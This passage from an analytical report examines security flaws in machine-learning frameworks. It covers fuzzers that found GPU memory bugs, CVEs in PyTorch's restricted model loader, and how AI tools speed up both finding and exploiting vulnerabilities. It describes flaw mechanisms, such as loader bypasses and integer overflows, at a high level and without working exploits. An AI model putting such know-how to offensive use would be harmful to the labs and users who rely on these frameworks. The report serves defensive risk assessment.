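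Each oracle misses some errors. A memory checker can't detect a wrong formula that stays within the array's bounds, and comparing frameworks can't reveal a mistake they all make.

GPU-Fuzz found 13 previously unknown bugs: seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Seven of the 13 involved faulty memory access, and five of those produced no error message. In one PyTorch operation, the code counted a tensor's elements with a 64-bit number and then stored the count in 32 bits, which can hold values only up to about 2.1 billion. Larger counts were stored incorrectly, and the GPU wrote outside the array. The fuzzer also found integer overflows in TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, very large tensors seem to be hard inputs for several separate teams.

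Li and colleagues ran GPU-Fuzz and NNSmith, an older fuzzer that generates whole models, on PyTorch five times each, for four hours per run. GPU-Fuzz recorded an average of 26 memory errors and 80 configuration errors per run. NNSmith recorded neither kind but found about 293 numerical disagreements. These totals probably count the same bugs many times, since the whole project found only seven new ones in PyTorch. Still, the comparison shows that the two fuzzers find different kinds of error.

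Earlier research found that GPUs do not stop a program from overwriting its own instructions, so writing outside an array can be dangerous. But to exploit this, an attacker would have to control the sizes involved, and in training the lab's own engineers choose them. Twelve of the 13 bugs were in convolution, pooling or padding, which matter more for images than for large language models. The tested PyTorch version, 2.3.1, was several releases old. For a lab, silent corruption from an unusual setting is a more realistic danger than a break-in through one of these bugs.

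### Finding bugs by reading the code

PHOENIX, a tool by Yang and colleagues, looks for bugs in PyTorch without running it. It mainly targets mismatches between layers, like the one they described between the Python interface and the C++ code.

A language model turns 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general types of security weakness into short descriptions of what can go wrong. For each description, the model names a function to search for, and the tool retrieves the real code. The model then writes a structured record of what each layer assumes about a tensor, such as its shape, number format and place in memory, and checks whether the next layer keeps to those assumptions. The tool repeats this ten times for each of the 56 starting points.

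PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, of which 31 were real bugs. Of the two conventional checkers run on the same code, Bandit, which examines Python, raised 172 alarms for one real bug, and Clang Static Analyzer, which examines C++, raised 218 that were all false. Without the step that retrieves real code, PHOENIX found only 17 bugs and its false alarms rose from five to 26.

Some of the bugs could affect training directly. In one pooling operation, a calculation left out the depth of the data, so the program could silently use gradients from the wrong part of a batch. Another bug was a missing pair of brackets in a check on memory that several GPUs share. For a 4,096-byte buffer with 4 bytes per entry and eight processes, the correct limit would be 4,096 ÷ (4 × 8) = 128. The faulty code would calculate 4,096 ÷ 4 × 8 = 8,192 and accept positions far beyond the end of the buffer. Other bugs were less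 serious, including inefficient code and misleading diagnostic information, so not all 31 could be used to attack PyTorch.

When similar tools keep finding the same bugs, that is poor evidence that few remain. Yang and colleagues also ran TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, two fuzzers that use language models. They found 12 and 15 bugs, with seven in common, for a total of 20 different bugs. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and the same method gives 12 × 15 ÷ 7, or about 26 bugs, which would leave about six to find. PHOENIX found 30 bugs that neither fuzzer had found, and missed 19 of theirs.

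Finding and confirming bugs went better than fixing them, with one exception:

| Search | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-Fuzz, three frameworks | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Zou and colleagues, three frameworks, crashes only | 19 | 16 | 2 |
| PHOENIX, PyTorch | 31 | 26 | 20 |

The PHOENIX team submitted its own patches with its findings, so the maintainers only had to review them. This probably explains most of the difference. The counts date from when each team wrote its paper, so they don't include later fixes. Li and colleagues also reported their bugs in public, so attackers could read about the 12 unfixed ones as soon as the maintainers could.

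None of the three projects tested JAX. Two tested TensorFlow, which can use the XLA compiler, but GPU-Fuzz called TensorFlow's operations one at a time, so it probably didn't reach XLA often. Labs that train on TPUs may depend more on other XLA users to find compiler bugs, as when Anthropic traced some of Claude's faulty answers to XLA in 2025. If the public record shows fewer bugs in JAX than in PyTorch, JAX's code may be cleaner, or fewer outsiders may have searched it.

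### Three flaws in loading saved models

Because pickle files can run code, PyTorch has a restricted loader that is supposed to accept only plain data. Two of the flaws below let a malicious file get past that restriction. The third, CVE-2026-4538, is in the loader for a newer format, PT2.

| Event | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 | CVE-2026-4538 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public trace | Version 2.6.0, January 2025 | Public issue, probably months before the advisory | Proposed fix, by 7 March 2026 |
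| Catalogue number reserved | 8 April 2025 | 26 January 2026 | 21 March 2026 |
| Entry published | 18 April 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 22 March 2026 |
| Fixed version | 2.6.0 | 2.10.0 | Debian listed none on 4 December 2026 |
| Severity out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 4.8 or 7.8 |

PyTorch released a fix for the April 2025 flaw in January, almost three months before the public warning, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw critical. Labs that had upgraded before the warning were already safe from it. A lab that had pinned version 2.5.1 had no public notice of the danger during those months, although anyone could have compared that version with the fixed one.

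Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reports that Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out in an advisory that PyTorch's own documentation treated the restricted loader as safe. Following the official advice had therefore left people exposed.

Nine months later, Zhou received credit for another flaw in the same loader. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes missing checks that let a file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. A lab that had upgraded to version 2.6.0 to fix the earlier flaw still had this one.

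It is harder to tell how long this repair took. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records that the catalogue number dates from the day before publication, so measuring from that date would make the response look almost instant. A Debian bug report by Salvatore links to a public PyTorch issue, number 163105, that probably appeared months before the January advisory. GitHub numbers issues and proposed changes in one sequence, and the proposed fix for CVE-2026-4538, from early March 2026, is number 176791. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, labels an issue-tracker link as containing an exploit. If that link is to the same issue, attackers had a public starting point well before most users had a warning.

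*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, April 2026) described a memory error that also got past the restricted loader. The error resembles the January flaw and may be the same one.

CVE-2026-4538 is a flaw that let PT2 files make PyTorch fall back on unrestricted pickle without telling the user. A contributor called ez-lbz noticed it and proposed a change to the code, then submitted the flaw to VulDB, a vulnerability database, on 7 March (ez-lbz, 2026, *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*). VulDB accepted the submission two weeks later and wrote in its published entry that the project "has not reacted yet".

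That sentence described a wait of about two weeks, but databases kept repeating it. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* still includes it and lists the flaw as a minor issue. The sentence can't show whether PyTorch's maintainers replied later. Debian's list of fixed versions is better evidence, and it was still empty almost nine months after the submission.

Severity scores for this flaw differ too. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) lists VulDB's score of 4.8, which assumes an attack would do limited damage. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) gives 7.8, using an older version of the scoring system and assuming serious damage. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4538* explains that scores for open-source components can also depend on the version and how a supplier built it. A lab that patched only flaws rated 7 or above would fix or ignore this one depending on which database it used.

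Related libraries have had longer waits. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers on behalf of researchers, reported one in PyTorch Image Models, a collection of vision models, on 5 February 2026. Its advisory, *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), came out 175 days later, with a fix available. A report of a flaw in another library, Hugging Face Transformers, went to a bug-bounty programme in November 2024. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) made the flaw public 409 days later as a zero-day, a flaw without a fix.

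### Why counting CVEs misleads

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. PyTorch's security policy tells users to treat models as programs and to run untrusted ones in isolation. It also says that the features for training across several machines are meant only for trusted networks. Under that policy, harmful code in a stranger's model file may be the user's responsibility rather than a defect in PyTorch. A bypass of the restricted loader is more clearly a defect, because PyTorch offered the loader as protection.

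CVE-2024-7804 shows how much a disputed entry can affect vulnerability figures. The entry concerned PyTorch's system for sending work between machines, which opened pickled messages from the network, according to Miggo's *CVE-2024-7804*. Corgea lists it, with a score of 9.8 out of 10, among 45 PyTorch advisories, but marks it as withdrawn. The withdrawal fits PyTorch's rule about trusted networks, but the behaviour could still help an intruder who already controlled one machine in a cluster.

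Some entries are poor. One on Debian's list describes a flaw in "PyTorch before 3.7.0", although PyTorch had reached only version 2.10 by January 2026. Others describe incorrect outputs, which may damage a model but give an attacker no obvious way in. Reports also arrive in batches. Eleven entries from early 2025 share stock phrases, and the eight newest have consecutive numbers. All eight appear to involve loading saved files, and Debian had fixed none of them by 4 December. A jump in the count may therefore mean that one person or company had started examining model files rather than that PyTorch had become worse.

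CVE counts can also understate the number of flaws, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. A lab's private framework would normally have no CVEs, however many flaws it had. So a lab can't choose between stacks by comparing their CVE totals. The number of serious flaws still open is more informative, as is the time from report to fix where the dates are available.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people repair them

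In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Carlini and colleagues tested, because the model was skilled at hacking. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source projects and publishes the results on a dashboard.

By 22 May, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. Over those 164 days, it reported about 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three, and the number without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458.

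Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws the models had produced, and judged 94 percent of those to be real. Anthropic said this human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports they received.

The count of 629 patches is too low if projects fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing, and many flaws were reported too recently to have been patched. The count of reported flaws may be too high, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 that no outside firm had checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November update removed many duplicates, so reports probably grew more after May than the totals suggest. A patch counts as soon as it exists upstream, even if nobody has installed it.

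The dashboard's public lists of CVEs and GitHub advisories include no machine-learning frameworks. We can infer little about PyTorch or JAX from this, since Anthropic names a project only after its disclosure window closes, which is the time maintainers get to repair a flaw before the details become public. The lists include the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and runc, a program that starts containers. Labs that use these benefit somewhat even if nobody has searched their framework for flaws.

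Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was much better at exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's own figures also give reason for caution about Claude's severity ratings. Of the findings that outside firms reviewed, Claude had rated 302 as critical, and the firms agreed on 170. They rated most of the others high, so they disagreed mainly about how urgent the flaws were.

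### What attackers have done with the same tools

There is little public sign that attackers have used PyTorch's loader flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that found no exploitation, but CISA made it on 30 January, three days after publication. For the April 2025 flaw, Docker shows a forecast of about a 0.2 percent chance of exploitation within a month. Such forecasts rely on activity that defenders can observe across the internet, so they would be a poor guide to the risk of a government quietly attacking one lab.

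Attackers have already used AI to find a new flaw in machine-learning software. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers took full control of a university server through MONAI Label, a medical-image labelling tool from a family of tools built on PyTorch. No patched version existed when the report came out. CISA flagged the flaw as being exploited, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

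AI also makes known flaws more dangerous to anyone who patches slowly. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) described a system that reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built 948 working attacks for $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per attack. Each attack gave full control of a machine to someone who already had limited access to it, so an attacker would still need a way in. But a lab can no longer treat an old flaw as safe on the assumption that an expert would need several weeks to turn it into an attack.

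In October 2026, PHP, a shared component that runs on an estimated 70 percent of websites, needed emergency repairs. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit its code and reported two critical flaws, and PHP released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers would act before the fixes were in place.

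SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but found no mass exploitation. As with Heartbleed, one set of fixes worked for a huge number of sites, but they all needed it in the same week. Some of the largest sites partially shut down to give themselves more time. A lab could similarly refuse outside files or cut network connections while it tested a fix.

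### Who gains more from faster discovery

Whether AI discovery helps defenders more than attackers depends heavily on how fast defenders act on what they find. Suppose attackers would find a particular flaw at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*. After defenders find it, a further time *R* passes before the lab has installed the fix. If the two searches are independent, the chance that attackers find the flaw while the lab is still exposed is

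1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] × e^(−*aR*)

The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the exponential is the chance that attackers then fail to find it before the lab has installed the fix. With invented numbers:

| Situation | *a* | *d* | *R* | Chance that attackers find it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search on both sides | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6 months | 24% |
| Only defenders search ten times as fast | 0.1 | 4 | 6 months | 7% |
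| Both sides search ten times as fast | 1 | 4 | 6 months | 51% |
| Both search and repair ten times as fast | 1 | 4 | 18 days | 24% |
| The same, but the lab waits another 90 days to install | 1 | 4 | 108 days | 40% |

Defenders gain a lot while only they have the better tools, which is the reason for giving them early access to a model such as Mythos. Once attackers catch up, faster discovery makes slow repairs much more dangerous, even though defenders are still four times as likely to find the flaw first. The MONAI Label attack suggests that some attackers already have capable tools.

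The formula understates the risk to a lab that delays installing a fix. It assumes attackers find flaws at a constant rate, but their search gets much easier once a fix is public. A lab that froze its framework for a three-month training run would be most exposed after the upstream developers had published a fix.

Shared code still has the advantage in finding flaws, and outsiders who find them can also supply patches, as the PHOENIX team did. But more AI searches will do little good in shared or private code if reports arrive faster than engineers can check them and fix the flaws. At the dashboard's recent pace of about three patches a day, patching the 4,458 flaws without a known patch would take about four years, even if nobody reported another.

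A lab's easiest improvement may be to apply fixes faster, since it controls that step. Engineers can add a single security fix to a pinned version without taking the whole new release, and they can rehearse doing so before a long run starts. Until the fix is in place, they can also limit what an attacker could do with the flaw. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, found that scanners for malicious model files mostly recognise known attacks, and that some still missed a flaw in the Keras framework weeks after it became public. Their tool monitors what a model does to the computer while it loads, trains or answers, and flags unusual behaviour, such as starting another program. It caught all 31 sample attacks and raised almost no false alarms on 77,974 public models. It would not detect a kernel that miscalculates,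 because the error does not change how the model interacts with the rest of the computer.
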